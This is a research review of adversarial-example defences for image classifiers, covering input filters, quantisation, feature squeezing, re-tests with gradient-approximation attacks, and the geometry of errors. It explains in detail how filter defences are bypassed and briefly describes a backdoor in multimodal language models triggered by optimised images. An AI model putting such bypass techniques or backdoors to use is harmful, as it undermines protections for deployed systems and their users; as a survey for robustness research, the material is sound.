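If pixel values are rounded to eight levels instead of 256, neighbouring levels are 255/7, or about 36, apart, with a threshold halfway between them. Suppose the pixel values are evenly spread and the attacker can shift each by up to 8. About 8/36, or 22%, of the values are close enough to a threshold to cross it in the direction the attacker wants. Rounding undoes the change to the other 78%. But each value that crosses jumps by 36 instead of 8, so the average shift is 0.22 × 36 ≈ 8, the same as without rounding.

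For a linear score, the attacker's expected effect therefore remains 8 per unit of weight. In the earlier CIFAR-10 example, where the weights had average magnitude m, the attack raised the output by about 96m. The expected increase is the same after rounding, and if all the weights have the same magnitude, it typically varies by only about 3m from image to image. The attacker doesn't have to know about the filter, because moving every value by 8 in the direction of its weight's sign already pushes every value that can usefully cross a rounding threshold over it.

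Rounding increases the Euclidean distance. A change of 8 to every value becomes a jump of 36 in 22% of them, which makes the total change about 2.1 times as large. In terms of the shrinking condition, rounding enlarges some differences and removes others. The values 18 and 19 become 0 and 36, so their difference grows by a factor of 36, while 19 and 54 both become 36.

Handwritten digits are a much better case, because most pixels in MNIST, the standard collection, are nearly black or nearly white. With two levels, the threshold is at mid-grey, so an attacker would have to change a black pixel by half the full range to cross it. The usual L-infinity budget is 0.3 of the range. If no pixel is within 0.3 of the threshold, every image in the ball rounds to the same image. L is then zero, and the whole ball is safe if the model labels that image correctly.

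Xu and colleagues describe an extreme case in which rounding amplifies small changes instead of removing them. An image whose values are all close to 0.5 looks plain grey, but an attacker can set each value to either 0.49 or 0.51 so that rounding to 0 or 1 produces any black-and-white picture. They therefore advise against relying on a single such filter. Their system compares the model's scores before and after filtering and flags an input if the scores differ too much.

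Real networks are not linear, so the figure of 8 does not predict how much a particular network's scores will change. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues consider a linear model a remarkably good approximation for small changes, but *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found significant non-linearity even close to the original input, and more of it in the direction of a one-step attack than in random directions. However, the number of values that cross a threshold does not depend on the model. A network behind this filter still receives an image in which up to 22% of the values, chosen by the attacker, have moved by a full step.

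### When can discretisation be proved to work?

In *Towards Understanding Limitations of Pixel Discretization Against Adversarial Attacks*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2018) asked whether a better choice of levels would help. They studied filters that replace each pixel with the nearest entry in a codebook, a short list of permitted colours. The entries should be far apart, so that an attacker cannot easily move a pixel from one to another. They should also represent the images well enough for a classifier to remain accurate.

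Evenly spaced codebook entries can fail the second requirement. Suppose an image has one pixel, with a value near 0.6 for one class and near 1 for the other. If the codebook contains only 0 and 1, every image becomes 1 and the classes are indistinguishable. Chen and colleagues therefore built codebooks from the data. One of their methods takes the most common colour in the training images as an entry, removes all colours within a chosen distance of it, and repeats.

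They proved that such a codebook works if the pixels form well-separated clusters. Let the true cluster centres be at least Γ apart, and let every clean pixel be within Γ/8 of its centre. Suppose that the learned entries are within ν of the true centres, where ν is less than Γ/16, and that the attacker's budget is at most 5ν. An attacked pixel is then less than

Γ/8 + 5ν + ν < Γ/2

from its own entry and more than Γ/2 from every other. It always goes to the right entry, and the attacker achieves nothing. The model only has to tolerate the error of up to ν in the codebook itself. Chen and colleagues describe this as a fivefold boost, since a model that withstands structured changes of size ν becomes safe against attacks of size 5ν.

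They also devised a certificate for individual images. If a pixel is at distance d from its nearest entry, an attacker with budget ε can move it only to entries closer than d + 2ε. The tester runs the model on every combination of the pixels' possible entries. If the model labels them all correctly, no attack within the budget can succeed.

With two levels on MNIST and a budget of 0.1, the certificate covered 96.43% of test digits, compared with 94.18% for the best previous method, which was considerably more complicated. The share fell to 69.01% at a budget of 0.15 and 4.31% at 0.3, mostly because more images had too many combinations to check. At 0.3, 95.67% of the digits had too many combinations, and the check found an error in only 0.02%, so the low coverage is weak evidence that the remaining digits are unsafe.

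Photographs lack the clusters that the proof requires. The CIFAR-10 training images contain about four million distinct colours, and Chen and colleagues found no clear gaps between groups of them. Using two entries for digits and 300 for CIFAR-10, they counted how many filtered images an attacker could produce from one original. For the median digit, about 47 of 784 pixels could change, giving 2⁴⁷ possibilities. For the median CIFAR-10 image, there were about 300²⁷⁶ possibilities.

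Changing the number of codebook entries doesn't solve the problem. For example, one-pixel images might have values that fall into many narrow stripes, with the two classes alternating from stripe to stripe. A small codebook would merge stripes from different classes, which ruins accuracy. A codebook large enough to separate them would have entries so close together that an attacker could easily move an image from one to another.

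Chen and colleagues conclude that discretisation is unlikely to make a vulnerable model robust except on very simple data, and their attacks on filtered photographs support this. The huge number of possible images does not prove that the model mislabels any of them. The argument also depends on the premise that ordinary models have errors very close to almost every input, so it is weaker for a model that is already robust. Chen and colleagues expect the same reasoning to apply to filters that replace whole patches, as quilting does.

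Feng, Feng and Prakash (2020), in *Content-Adaptive Pixel Discretization to Improve Model Robustness*, relaxed one of the restrictions by making a separate codebook for each image. An image with a few dominant colours may have well-separated clusters even when the dataset as a whole does not. They proved that this can give stronger guarantees than a fixed codebook on some datasets. Before choosing the codebook entries, they blur the image to move altered pixel values back towards the originals.

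### When small errors grow inside the network

Engineers often round values inside a network too, storing them with only a few bits to make the network faster. Lin, Gan and Han (2019), in *Defensive Quantization*, found that this can make a network more vulnerable to attack, although one might expect it to remove small perturbations. On CIFAR-10, a full-precision network kept 39.3% accuracy under a one-step attack with a budget of eight levels. The same type of network kept 30.2% with five bits and 14.1% with three, even though using five bits barely changed clean accuracy.

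Lin and colleagues compared the first layer's output for 128 clean images with its output for attacked versions, before and after rounding to three bits. Rounding brought the two outputs closer together for perturbation budgets up to about three levels and pushed them further apart for larger ones. The difference then grew through later layers, which they call error amplification. They argue that rounding works on input images because the perturbation is still small there.

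Size cannot be the whole explanation, because the calculation above implies that, for evenly spread values, rounding increases the Euclidean distance for any uniform change smaller than the spacing between levels. Small changes probably disappeared in their experiment because the values were not evenly spread. The layer clips values to between 0 and 6, so many are likely to sit exactly at an end of the range, half a step from the nearest threshold. They behave like the black and white pixels in a digit, which rounding restores unless the change is large enough to reach a threshold.

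Lin and colleagues' remedy is to limit how much each layer can amplify a change. A network's Lipschitz constant is at most the product of its layers' constants, so twenty layers with a gain of 1.2 each could enlarge a change up to 38 times. They added a training penalty that keeps each layer's gain close to 1. With the strongest penalty in their main comparison, accuracy under the one-step attack rose to 49.1% at full precision and 51.8% with five bits. Rounding to five bits now helped, but it added only 2.7 points, compared with almost ten from the penalty. Most of the improvement came from retraining the model, which is not possible for a deployer who can only filter the inputs to a finished one.

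## Do input filters hold when the attacker knows about them?

An input filter often undoes an attack if the attacker did not know the filter was there. Early papers on filters mostly tested this case. The attacker had the model's weights and computed adversarial examples for the bare model f, and the researchers then ran those examples through the filter T. An attacker who knows about the filter can instead search for inputs that cause errors in the whole system, f(T(x)). Such attacks have since become routine, so the tests from 2017 to 2024 described below are now of historical interest. Papers from 2025 and 2026 still find, however, that filters do better against attackers who don't know about them.

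### Feature squeezing and its re-tests

Xu and colleagues ran up to eleven attacks on undefended networks for three datasets, using 100 images per attack. On CIFAR-10, the attacks cut average accuracy to 2.27%. Passing the same attacked images through a 2 by 2 median filter raised it to 77.27%, though the filter also lowered clean accuracy from 94.84% to 89.29%. Reducing the colours to four bits raised accuracy under attack to only 44.82%. On MNIST, rounding to black and white raised accuracy under attack from 13.00% to 62.70% and left clean accuracy almost unchanged.

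They recommended the detector mentioned earlier, which compares the model's scores before and after filtering, rather than a filter on its own. For each filter, the detector adds up the absolute differences between the two lists of scores, giving a total between 0 and 2. If a two-class model gives scores of 0.9 and 0.1 before filtering and 0.2 and 0.8 after, the total is 1.4. The detector rejects the image if the largest total over all the filters exceeds a threshold, which they set so that about 5% of clean images would be rejected. At the CIFAR-10 threshold of 1.14, the detector would reject the image in the example.

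Against attackers unaware of the filters, the detector caught 98.15% of successful adversarial examples overall on MNIST, 84.53% on CIFAR-10 and 85.94% on ImageNet. It wrongly rejected 4% to 8% of clean images. On CIFAR-10, however, it caught only 21% of examples from a one-step attack and 55% from a simple many-step attack. Xu and colleagues suspected that these attacks make larger changes than a filter can remove. But the many-step attack made smaller changes, in both L2 and L-infinity distance, than another attack whose examples the detector caught at least 98% of the time.

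In *Adversarial Example Defenses*, He, Wei and colleagues (2017) gave the attacker full knowledge of an earlier version of the defence. Their attack searches for the smallest L2 change that causes an error. A median filter has a usable gradient, so they included it in the model under attack. Rounding does not, so they ran the search without it, checked after each step whether the image still fooled the model once rounded, and restarted from many random points. To beat the detector, they used the gradients of the unfiltered and median-filtered branches together and kept only examples that scored below the detection threshold.

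The attack succeeded on every image for each defence in the table, which gives the average L2 change it needed.

| Defence | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.38 | 0.214 |
| Fewer colour levels (1 bit for MNIST, 3 for CIFAR-10) | 3.86 | 0.945 |
| 2 by 2 median filter | 1.57 | 0.205 |
| Detector using both filters | 4.76 | 0.601 |

The median filter, which had done best on CIFAR-10 against unaware attackers, gave no measurable protection. Reducing the colours appears to have made the attacker's task harder, but the figure of 0.945 is probably too high. An example that passes the detector will nearly always fool the model after colour reduction too, so beating the detector should take at least as large a change as beating colour reduction alone. The detector was beaten with an average change of only 0.601, so the attack on colour reduction evidently missed closer errors. Even 0.601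 is somewhat outside the usual L2 budget of 0.5, so these averages do not show that most balls of radius 0.5 contain an error the detector misses. The detector still could not recognise the errors it was given. The CIFAR-10 adversarial examples scored 0.168 on average and the original images 0.225, so the attacked images looked more normal than the clean ones.

Xu and colleagues replied in a later version of their paper. The same attack succeeded on 68% of images when they ran it on their own MNIST network, with a much lower threshold than He and colleagues had used. They also objected that the attacker was free to "modify any pixel arbitrarily". The successful examples changed some pixels by about 0.8 of the full range, and many no longer looked like the original digit. When Xu and colleagues clipped every change to 0.3, the usual L-infinity budget for MNIST, the success rate fell to 1%.

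The objection is fair for MNIST, where changes of 0.3 rarely survive rounding. Clipping is still a lenient test, because an attack that minimises L2 distance tends to make large changes to a few pixels, and clipping removes those changes. A search that stays inside the cube from the start would be a stronger test. The objection is much weaker for CIFAR-10, where the changes were small and He and colleagues judged them imperceptible. Xu and colleagues did not repeat the attack on CIFAR-10 because they had no version of their non-local filter that the attack software could use.

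Drawing the rounding threshold at random for each run cut the attack's success rate from 68% to 17%. An attacker who prepared for three thresholds at once raised it back to 46.5%, though with larger changes to the input.

Sharma and Chen (2018), in *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength*, showed that an attacker may not need to know about the detector. They ran ordinary attacks against the original paper's networks, filters and thresholds, but required the wrong label to win by a wider margin. On CIFAR-10, a standard L2 attack aiming for any wrong label got past the detector 32% of the time at the original margin, with an average change of 0.274. Wider margins raised its success to 78%, with an average change of 0.712, and then to 96%, with an average change of 1.416. A many-step L-infinity attack reached 100% with a budget of 0.07, or about 18 levels.

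Most of these successes exceed the usual budgets, and on MNIST the L-infinity attack needed changes of 0.9, which Sharma and Chen concede are plainly visible. The 32% result is more important because the changes were, on average, well within the usual budget. Xu and colleagues had tested this L2 attack only with a particular wrong label as its goal, and that version never beat the detector at the original margin. Allowing any wrong label was enough to get 32% of the images through.

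### How a filter hides the slope

Guo and colleagues concluded that a good filter should be non-differentiable, so that an attacker has no gradient to follow. They expected median filtering to be weak because it is differentiable. Their preferred defences, total-variation minimisation and quilting, involve discrete choices and random draws.

Guo and colleagues tested on ImageNet and measured an attack's strength as the length of the change divided by the length of the image, with both treated as vectors. If a typical pixel value is about half of full brightness, a ratio of 0.06 corresponds to changing each value by around eight of the 256 brightness levels. At that strength, a network retrained on quilted images was 64% to 66% accurate on adversarial examples computed for an ordinary network, compared with 70% on clean images. When the attacker had the retrained network but did not know about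 the filter, accuracy was 31% to 40% with quilting and 31% to 48% with total-variation minimisation. JPEG compression and colour reduction gave weak protection in this second test. From results like these, Guo and colleagues claimed that their best defences stopped 60% of attacks by someone who had the network's weights and 90% by someone who did not.

The missing slope is easiest to see with rounding. Suppose a filter with eight levels turns a pixel value of 50 into 36. Values of 49 and 51 also become 36, so a tiny change to the pixel has no effect on the loss. By the chain rule, the slope that the attacker sees is

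(slope of T at x) × (slope of the loss at T(x)).

A staircase function has zero slope everywhere except at its jumps, where the slope is undefined. Between jumps, the first factor, the slope of T, is therefore zero. This makes the product zero however steep the loss is at T(x), so an attack that follows the gradient will not change the input.

This does not affect the errors. Whether some x′ in the ball satisfies f(T(x′)) ≠ y depends only on the values of T and f, not on their slopes. If the pixel rises from 50 to 55, the filter's output jumps from 36 to 73, and the model's answer may well change. The attacker's only difficulty is finding out that the pixel should go up.

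Athalye, Carlini and Wagner solved this in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* with Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation. The attacker runs the image through the real filter and the model to get the loss, then replaces the filter with a smooth function that roughly resembles it when working backwards to find the slope. Most filters return something close to their input, so the simplest replacement is a function that returns its input unchanged and has a slope of 1. The formula above then gives the slope of the loss at T(x), which the attacker can compute as usual.

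In the example, the model's slope at 36 might indicate that a brighter pixel would raise the loss. The attacker moves the pixel from 50 to 52 and then 54, and the loss stays the same. At 56 the filter's output jumps, and the loss changes. The stand-in is wrong at every point of the staircase but right on average, because the output rises by as much as the input over the full range. Each attack step is less accurate than a true gradient step, so the attack often needs more steps. The attacker must also keep the real filter when computing the loss. Using the stand-in there too made the attack much less effective against one defence and useless against another.

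Athalye and colleagues used this method to re-test the filters of Guo and colleagues on 1,000 ImageNet images, with a different network. They first reproduced the original result, in which the strongest defences kept over 60% accuracy at a ratio of 0.01, or little more than one level per pixel value. They then attacked with knowledge of the filter. The simple stand-in was enough for colour reduction and JPEG compression. For total-variation minimisation and quilting, they also averaged the slope over many random draws. At the same ratio, accuracy with the strongest defence fell to 0%, and the attack always produced the wrong label they had picked at random.

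Guo and colleagues stated that they tested an attacker who did not know the filter, so their measurements remain valid. But the argument that a non-differentiable filter would be hard to bypass failed. They told Athalye and colleagues that quilting may be stronger against an attacker who doesn't know exactly how it works, which is consistent with both sets of results.

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences presented at one 2018 conference as secure against white-box attackers. Seven relied on making gradients unusable to the attacker, and the team's new attacks broke six of the seven completely and the other partly.

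### Does the choice of filter matter?

In *Analysis of Random Perturbations for Robust Convolutional Neural Networks*, Dziedzic and Krishnan (2020) found that the size of the disturbance a filter causes matters much more than its type. They compared colour reduction, compression that discards some frequencies, compression that keeps only an image's main components, and several kinds of random noise, plotting accuracy against how far each method moved the image in L2 distance. Against unaware attackers the curves nearly coincided, peaking at about 85% on CIFAR-10 and 70% on ImageNet. This gives little reason to expect that one filter suits natural images much better than the rest, or that an attacker would have to know which one the defender had picked.

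Their explanation is that an attack that minimises the change to an image ends up at a fragile point, where the model's scores respond strongly to any further change. Almost any disturbance of the right size then restores the original label. This would also explain Sharma and Chen's result, since the original label is harder to restore when an example is misclassified by a wider margin.

If the filters all work in the same way, an attack prepared for one should often beat another. Dziedzic and Krishnan tested this on CIFAR-10 with an attacker who knows that the defender disturbs the input but not by which method. The attacker assumes strong Laplace noise and takes a single step to adapt to it. On the resulting images, accuracy was 3% with frequency compression, 23% with colour reduction, 25% with the other compression method and 24% with Gaussian noise. Accuracy was higher with two noisier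 defences, at 39% and 47%. With no limit on the number of adaptive steps, the attacker could reduce accuracy to zero.

Attacks did not transfer equally well in every direction. Images prepared for frequency compression left accuracy at around 80% or higher with every other method, so the attacker does best to prepare for a strong disturbance. A defender gains little by keeping the choice of filter secret. But the comparison covered only simple disturbances, not quilting or learned denoisers.

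Dziedzic and Krishnan also tested frequency compression against an attacker who knew about it, using a different network. The network kept up to 50% accuracy against an unaware attacker at an L2 distance of 0.4. Accuracy fell to 0% once the attacker computed gradients through the filter.

### When a filter makes the model less robust

An input filter can make an adversarially trained network less robust, whereas an ordinary network has almost no robust accuracy to lose. Thermometer encoding, which replaces each colour value with a row of zeros and ones, is an early example. Its proposers combined it with adversarial training and reported 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8 levels. Athalye and colleagues replaced each jump from zero to one with a ramp when computing slopes, and accuracy fell to 30%. A network adversarially trained without the encoding kept about 50%. They attributed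 the difference to training the encoded network against a weaker attack, which could not follow the encoding's slope properly. Without adversarial training, accuracy with the encoding fell from 50% to 0%.

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Improving White-box Robustness of Pre-processing Defenses via Joint Adversarial Training*, found a similar loss with learned denoisers. They placed each of three published denoisers in front of an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network and ran a forty-step attack with a budget of 8/255 and full access to the denoiser and the network. Accuracy under attack was 43.29% for the network alone and 27.35%, 13.71% and 7.86% with the denoisers. Clean accuracy stayed between 82% and 83%, so tests on ordinary images alone would not have revealed the loss.

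Zhou and colleagues give two causes. First, the developers trained the denoisers on adversarial examples computed for the classifier alone, which do not resemble attacks on the denoiser and classifier together. Second, attackers can fool the denoiser too. In one test, the attacked images differed from the originals by an average of 7.51, measured as the sum of absolute changes, and denoising increased this to 18.68, about two and a half times as much.

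To fix this, they train the denoiser on adversarial examples computed at each step against the denoiser and classifier together, and they update only the denoiser. The training penalises wrong labels, differences between the model's internal responses to clean and attacked images, and pixel differences between the denoised image and the original. This raised accuracy under the same attack to 41.65%. Accuracy reached 43.89% when they also let the classifier change during training and then placed the resulting denoiser in front of the original network.

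The new denoisers remove most of the harm but add almost no protection. Across three adversarially trained networks, accuracy with them ranged from 1.8 points below to 0.6 points above that of the unfiltered network. The first version raised clean accuracy by about one point, though. A classifier that is already robust therefore gains little from a denoiser, which is a second network to train and run.

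### Sabre and the danger of a broken test

The attacks that defeat filters were well known by 2024, but a defence can still look strong if its developers run those attacks incorrectly. Sabre, a pre-processing defence, was accepted that year at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a major computer security conference. In *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024), Nicholas Carlini reports that the published evaluation showed clear signs of gradient masking. He traced the cause to a bug in the evaluation code, and correcting one line cut Sabre's robust accuracy to 0%.

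Sabre's developers then changed the defence and added a component that their paper had not described. Carlini found a second bug in the new version and could again remove it by changing one line.

Here the code accidentally flattened the slope, which quantising filters do by design. Both affect an attack in the same way and produce the same symptoms, several of which Athalye and colleagues had listed in 2018. An attack with no limit on the size of the change should always succeed, and allowing larger changes should produce more errors. A many-step attack should do at least as well as a one-step attack, and random guessing should not find errors that a gradient attack misses. If a defence fails any of these checks, the most likely explanation is a faulty attack. They also advised developers to design a new attack whenever they modify a defence after testing it, because resistance to the old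 attack is little evidence that the modified defence works.

### Filter tests from 2025 and 2026

Recent re-tests have moved beyond image classifiers. The largest drop comes from *GateDrain* (2026), which studies systems where a small model on a device answers easy queries and sends uncertain ones to a larger model in the cloud. The attacker tries to run up the cloud bill by making the small model uncertain. *GateDrain* tested twelve filter settings on 1,000 images, with a budget of 8/255 and forty attack steps. Several filters appeared to help against an attacker who did not know about them. Once the attacker adapted, at least 99.8% of the attacked images went to the cloud under every setting, and all of them did under six. The attack targets the model's confidence, which may be easier to shift than its label, so these figures do not carry over directly to robust accuracy.

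*ARB4WM* (2026) tested filters on world models, which help control a simulated robot or vehicle by learning to predict the results of actions. Filtering recovered part of the performance lost to attacks designed without knowledge of the filter, but much less when the attacker accounted for it. Results also varied by task. Smoothing did relatively well in a plate-sliding task, where coarse shapes are enough, but in a balancing task it could blur the thin pole that the controller needs to see.

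*Cross-Modal Backdoor Attack on Connector-based Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) examines a somewhat different threat, in which an attacker tampers with the component that passes image information to a language model, then uses a specially optimised image to trigger the hidden behaviour. Filters could stop an image from working if it had been optimised without them. The paper calls this protection "brittle" because an attacker who included the same filter in the optimisation could still trigger the behaviour.

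Some current papers test filters only against attackers who do not know about them. *MissClick* (2026) attacks models that look at a screenshot and decide where to click. JPEG compression and a mild blur each cut the success of an unaware attack from about 75% to below 21% on one model and from 73% to below 17% on another. Compression also lowered the first model's clean accuracy from 84.20% to 79.25%. The researchers say that these results do not establish robustness against an attacker who optimises through the filter, and the earlier re-tests suggest that both defences would fail against such an attacker.

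Recent papers also claim that combinations of filters can hold. *DRIFT* (2025) confirms that JPEG compression and a defence that combines many random transformations fall below 10% accuracy on two networks under adaptive attacks at 4/255. It proposes its own ensemble of filters and reports 60.19% accuracy on another network against a many-step attack that uses a stand-in for the filters and averages over randomness, and 58.73% against AutoAttack adapted in the same way. This is the right kind of attack, but the evaluation uses half the usual CIFAR-10 budget, and DRIFT's developers designed and ran the attack themselves, as Sabre's had done. Stalder and colleagues report that noise and a bilateral filter together give more robustness than the sum of their separate effects.

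## What if the errors lie among the true examples themselves?

Even the ideal filter described earlier leaves true examples unchanged, so it cannot correct the model's mistakes on them. An attacker can still succeed by moving from one true example to a nearby one that the model misclassifies.

A filter's usefulness therefore depends on where the errors in the ball lie. Researchers often assume that realistic inputs occupy a thin, curved region of the input space, called the data manifold. An error on the data is a misclassified input inside this region, so it could turn up in ordinary use. An error off the data is a misclassified input outside it, which would almost never occur unless someone constructed it. Input filters are designed for errors off the data. With photographs, it is hard to check which kind an attacker has found, because nobody knows exactly where the region lies.

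### Two spheres in 500 dimensions

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) avoided this problem by inventing a dataset in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, better known as *Adversarial Spheres*. Each example is a random point on one of two concentric spheres in 500-dimensional space, with radii of 1 and 1.3, and the classifier has to tell which sphere the point is on. An attacker who moves a point along its own sphere always produces another true example with the same correct label.

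A network with two hidden layers of 1,000 units, trained on 50 million points, made no errors on 10 million new points from each sphere. A deliberate search for errors then used projected gradient descent for up to 1,000 steps, rescaling the point to its original length after each step so that it stayed on its sphere. Starting from random points on the inner sphere, the search found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from the starting point. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

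The effect depended on the number of dimensions. In 100 dimensions the average distance was about 0.7. In lower dimensions the search found no errors, though it may have missed some.

A simpler model shows how errors can be so rare and yet so close. Its decision boundary is

α₁z₁² + α₂z₂² + … + α₅₀₀z₅₀₀² = 1,

where z is the input after a rotation and the α's are learned coefficients. The model is perfect only if every coefficient lies between 1/1.3² ≈ 0.59 and 1. Suppose one coefficient is 1.2. The point at distance 1 along that axis gives a sum of 1.2, so the model wrongly assigns it to the outer sphere. But a random point spreads its length over all 500 axes, so its sum is close to the average coefficient, and values that are too high cancel out values that are too low. An attacker looks for the few directions in which they don't cancel.

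After training on a million points, this model also made no errors in 20 million tests, although at least 325 of its 500 coefficients were outside the correct range. With an unlimited supply of new training points, it learned a perfect boundary, with no adversarial examples on either sphere. In another run, Gilmer and colleagues started from a perfect boundary and continued training. The average loss fell, but the worst case became much worse, and after 1,000 steps they could find adversarial examples again.

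### How the error rate limits the distance

The main theorem in the paper applies to any classifier for these spheres, whatever its design. If the classifier labels a share p of the inner sphere correctly, where p is at least one half, then the average distance from a random point on that sphere to the nearest error is at most about

Φ⁻¹(p) / √n.

Here n is the number of dimensions, and Φ⁻¹(p) is the point below which a share p of a bell curve lies, measured in standard deviations above the mean.

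The proof starts from the arrangement of errors that is best for the defender. For a given error rate, the average distance from a point on the sphere to the nearest error is greatest when all the errors form a single spherical cap, the part of the sphere on one side of a flat cut. The rest of the proof calculates this distance for a cap.

On an ordinary globe, a cap around the north pole that covers 1% of the surface reaches down to a latitude of about 78.5°. In high dimensions, nearly all of the surface lies close to the equator. A random point's height above or below the equator roughly follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1/√n, which is 0.045 for n = 500. A cap that contains 1% of the points must therefore start 2.326 standard deviations up, at a height of 2.326/22.36 ≈ 0.104, or a latitude of about 6°. If the errors fill this cap, a typical point is only about 0.10 from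 an error.

Lowering the error rate increases this distance very slowly, as the formula shows for 500 dimensions:

| Error rate on the inner sphere | Greatest possible average distance to an error |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.104 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.166 |
| 1 in a million | 0.213 |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.251 |

A developer would have to reduce the error rate from 1% to about 1 in 600,000 to double the distance.

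Gilmer and colleagues compared this limit with 60 trained models, covering three designs and five sizes of training set. Wherever the error rate was high enough to measure, the average distance was close to the theoretical maximum. A network with eight hidden layers and 29 million parameters followed much the same curve as the simple model above. Their first network fits less well. It made no errors on 10 million inner points, which implies an error rate below about 3 in 10 million. At that rate, the formula allows an average distance of at least 0.22. The measured distance was only 0.18, so geometry does not fully explain that network's weakness.

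### What the theorem means for the two kinds of defence

The ideal filter for this dataset would rescale every input to a length of 1 or 1.3, whichever is nearer. This would remove any change that moves a point off its sphere but leave changes along the sphere intact, the kind that produced the errors at 0.18.

The theorem's limit still applies when a filter also moves true examples, because the filter and model together form a classifier, f(T(x)). The filter can raise the limit only by making this combined system more accurate on unaltered points, but many of the filters in the previous section made image classifiers less accurate. On the spheres, a filter that raised the error rate from 5% to 10% would lower the limit from 0.074 to 0.057.

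A post-processor that preserves labels leaves all these errors in place, though coarser scores could make them harder to find. That might matter when 20 million random points contain none.

Detectors face a similar problem. Gilmer and colleagues argue that most errors on this dataset are a small step away from some correctly classified point, so adversarial examples are ordinary errors. A detector cannot find them by looking for signs of tampering, because an error on the sphere has none. A lower error rate does help, whether it comes from more data or from a model better suited to the task.

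### Robust classifiers for the same spheres

The theorem limits classifiers that make errors, but it does not make the task impossible. *Constructing a provably adversarially-robust classifier from a high accuracy one* (Głuch and Urbanke, 2019) points out that a simple rule solves it perfectly. The rule chooses the inner sphere if the point's length is at most 1.15. An attacker has to move a point by 0.15, half the gap between the spheres, before the label can change.

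That rule uses knowledge of how the data were made. Garg, Sharan and colleagues (2018) showed in *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* that a robust classifier can also be learned from a modest number of examples. Their method links any two training points closer together than a threshold, here about 1.49. In high dimensions, two random points on the inner sphere are almost always about 1.41 apart, so nearly all are linked. Points on the outer sphere are about 1.84 from each other and 1.64 from inner points, so they have no links. A new point's links therefore show which sphere it is on, and moving the point by up to 0.0375 does not change them. The method uses eigenvectors of a matrix describing the links to turn this pattern into numerical features, on which a simple classifier can be trained.

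Garg and colleagues proved that these features fail on only a tiny share of points, and that this share shrinks exponentially as the dimension grows. This agrees with the theorem, since a classifier with so few errors can keep them far away. But the guaranteed radius of 0.0375 is only about a fifth of the average distance to the errors that Gilmer and colleagues found on the sphere for their ordinary network, and the proof needs a high dimension. Even in 500 dimensions, about 1 in 130 pairs of inner points are too far apart to be linked, by the bell-curve approximation.

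The method could count as pre-processing, because its features replace the input to the classifier. But those features already separate the two classes almost perfectly, so the method does much more than clean the input.

### Do images behave like points on a sphere?

A sphere looks the same in every direction, so even the best arrangement of errors lies close to nearly every point on it. Images vary much more in some directions than in others, which lets a classifier keep its errors away from most examples.

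Gilmer and colleagues tested this on the handwritten digits of MNIST. They divided the input space with a flat boundary perpendicular to the direction in which the digits vary most, so that 1% of the images lay beyond it. If a model were wrong on everything beyond the boundary and nothing else, the average L2 distance from an image to the nearest error would be 6.59. An ordinary network with an error rate of 0.7% had an average distance of 1.3. The adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues had twice the error rate, 1.4%, but an estimated distance of 5.0. That estimate may be too high, because an attack can miss closer errors. Still, the flat boundary shows that a 1% error rate does not by itself force errors to be as close to the digits as the ordinary network's were, so lowering the error rate is not the only way to gain robustness on real data.

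Later work measured the geometric limit on photographs by searching for a set that contains at least 5% of the CIFAR-10 images but has as few others as possible within 8/255 of it. If a model's errors formed this set, its robust accuracy would be as high as the geometry allows. *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019) searched among sets made from simple shapes and concluded that geometry was "not the sole reason" for the weakness of existing classifiers. Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, instead used half spaces, which lie on one side of a flat cut and are provably the best choice for some bell-curve distributions. The earlier search found a set with 18.1% of images in it or within 8/255 of it, and the half-space search reduced this to 6.3%.

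A classifier with about 5% clean error could therefore, in principle, have a robust accuracy of almost 94%. The most robust model in Bunzel's collection reached only about 75%, so the sphere argument can explain only a small part of the shortfall. However, Prescott and colleagues showed only that such a classifier exists. They defined it using the correct label of every image, and they do not know whether any training method could learn it.

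*Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018) gives a more pessimistic result for data on a single sphere, whatever the shape of the decision boundary. If a classifier assigns at least half the sphere to classes other than a given one, almost every point on the sphere is in or close to that region. In 500 dimensions, nearly 99% of the sphere is inside a given half or within 0.1 of it. The argument holds even if the classifier makes no errors on clean data, but only if the examples of a class are spread widely over the sphere.

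*From Approximation to Emergence* objects to that assumption because real images are not spread evenly over a sphere and may lie near a structured region of much lower dimension. It concludes that the sphere mechanism likely does not explain practical adversarial examples by itself.

### Where do image classifiers' errors lie?

If most nearby errors lie outside the set of true examples, a good enough filter could remove them. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, tested this with images of the letters A to J, generated from 1,000 fonts by shifting, rotating, scaling and shearing them. Because they knew the generating process, they could find the closest true example to any altered image. They attacked ordinary classifiers with an L-infinity budget of 0.3, then replaced each adversarial example with its closest true example, which was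 almost always the original image. The attack had moved the images almost at right angles to the data, which is the easiest kind of change for a filter to undo.

These attacks were not restricted to true examples. Stutz and colleagues searched only among true examples, by changing the settings that generate a letter, such as its shift and rotation, and still found errors, though with considerably more difficulty. They did the same for handwritten characters using a learned generator, and the resulting changes were meaningful, such as removing the tail of an 8. They classed these errors as ordinary failures to generalise, and training on them made the models more accurate on new images. The search limited the change in the generator's settings rather than in the pixels, so some of these errors may involve larger pixel changes than the usual limit allows.

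Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) offer a different geometric explanation in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, in which errors on inputs unlike the real data dominate. They studied a network's confident region for each class, meaning all the inputs it assigns to that class with more than 90% confidence. By their measures, the real images of a CIFAR-10 class vary in only 10 to 20 dimensions, while an ordinary network's confident region for the class extends in about 3,060 of the 3,072 dimensions of the input space. Most of that region looks like noise to a person. Because it fills so much of the input space, almost any image is close to the confident region of a wrong class.

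Across 18 networks, those with higher robust accuracy had confident regions of lower dimension, down to about 250 for the most robust. This correlation does not establish the cause. The measurement is also biased towards high values for ordinary networks, because each sample starts as random noise and moves only until the network is confident. If a tiny step is enough, the samples remain almost as varied as the noise. Salvatore and colleagues say there is no consensus on why adversarial examples exist.

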